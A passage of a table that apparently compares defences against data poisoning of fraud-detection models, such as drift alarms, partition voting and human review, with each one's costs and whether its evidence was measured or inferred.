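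| Drift alarms and batch tests | Large or sudden harm from new data | Needless investigations and delayed updates | False drift alarms measured on payments; the rest inferred |
| Artificial frauds | Thieves who imitate customers | 13% to 83% more false positives | Measured on payments at one bank |
| Trimming and bounded losses | Rows that the model fits badly | Less influence for the first cases of a new fraud | Inferred |
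| Partition voting | A stated number of poisoned rows | Too few frauds for each model | Inferred for payments; loss of accuracy measured on images |
| Voting among older models | Poison that began recently | Slow response to new fraud | Inferred for payments; loss of accuracy measured on news headlines |
| Human review and gradual release | Harmful changes that reviewers can recognise | Staff time, mistakes and later updates | Review time and mistakes measured on payments; delay inferred |
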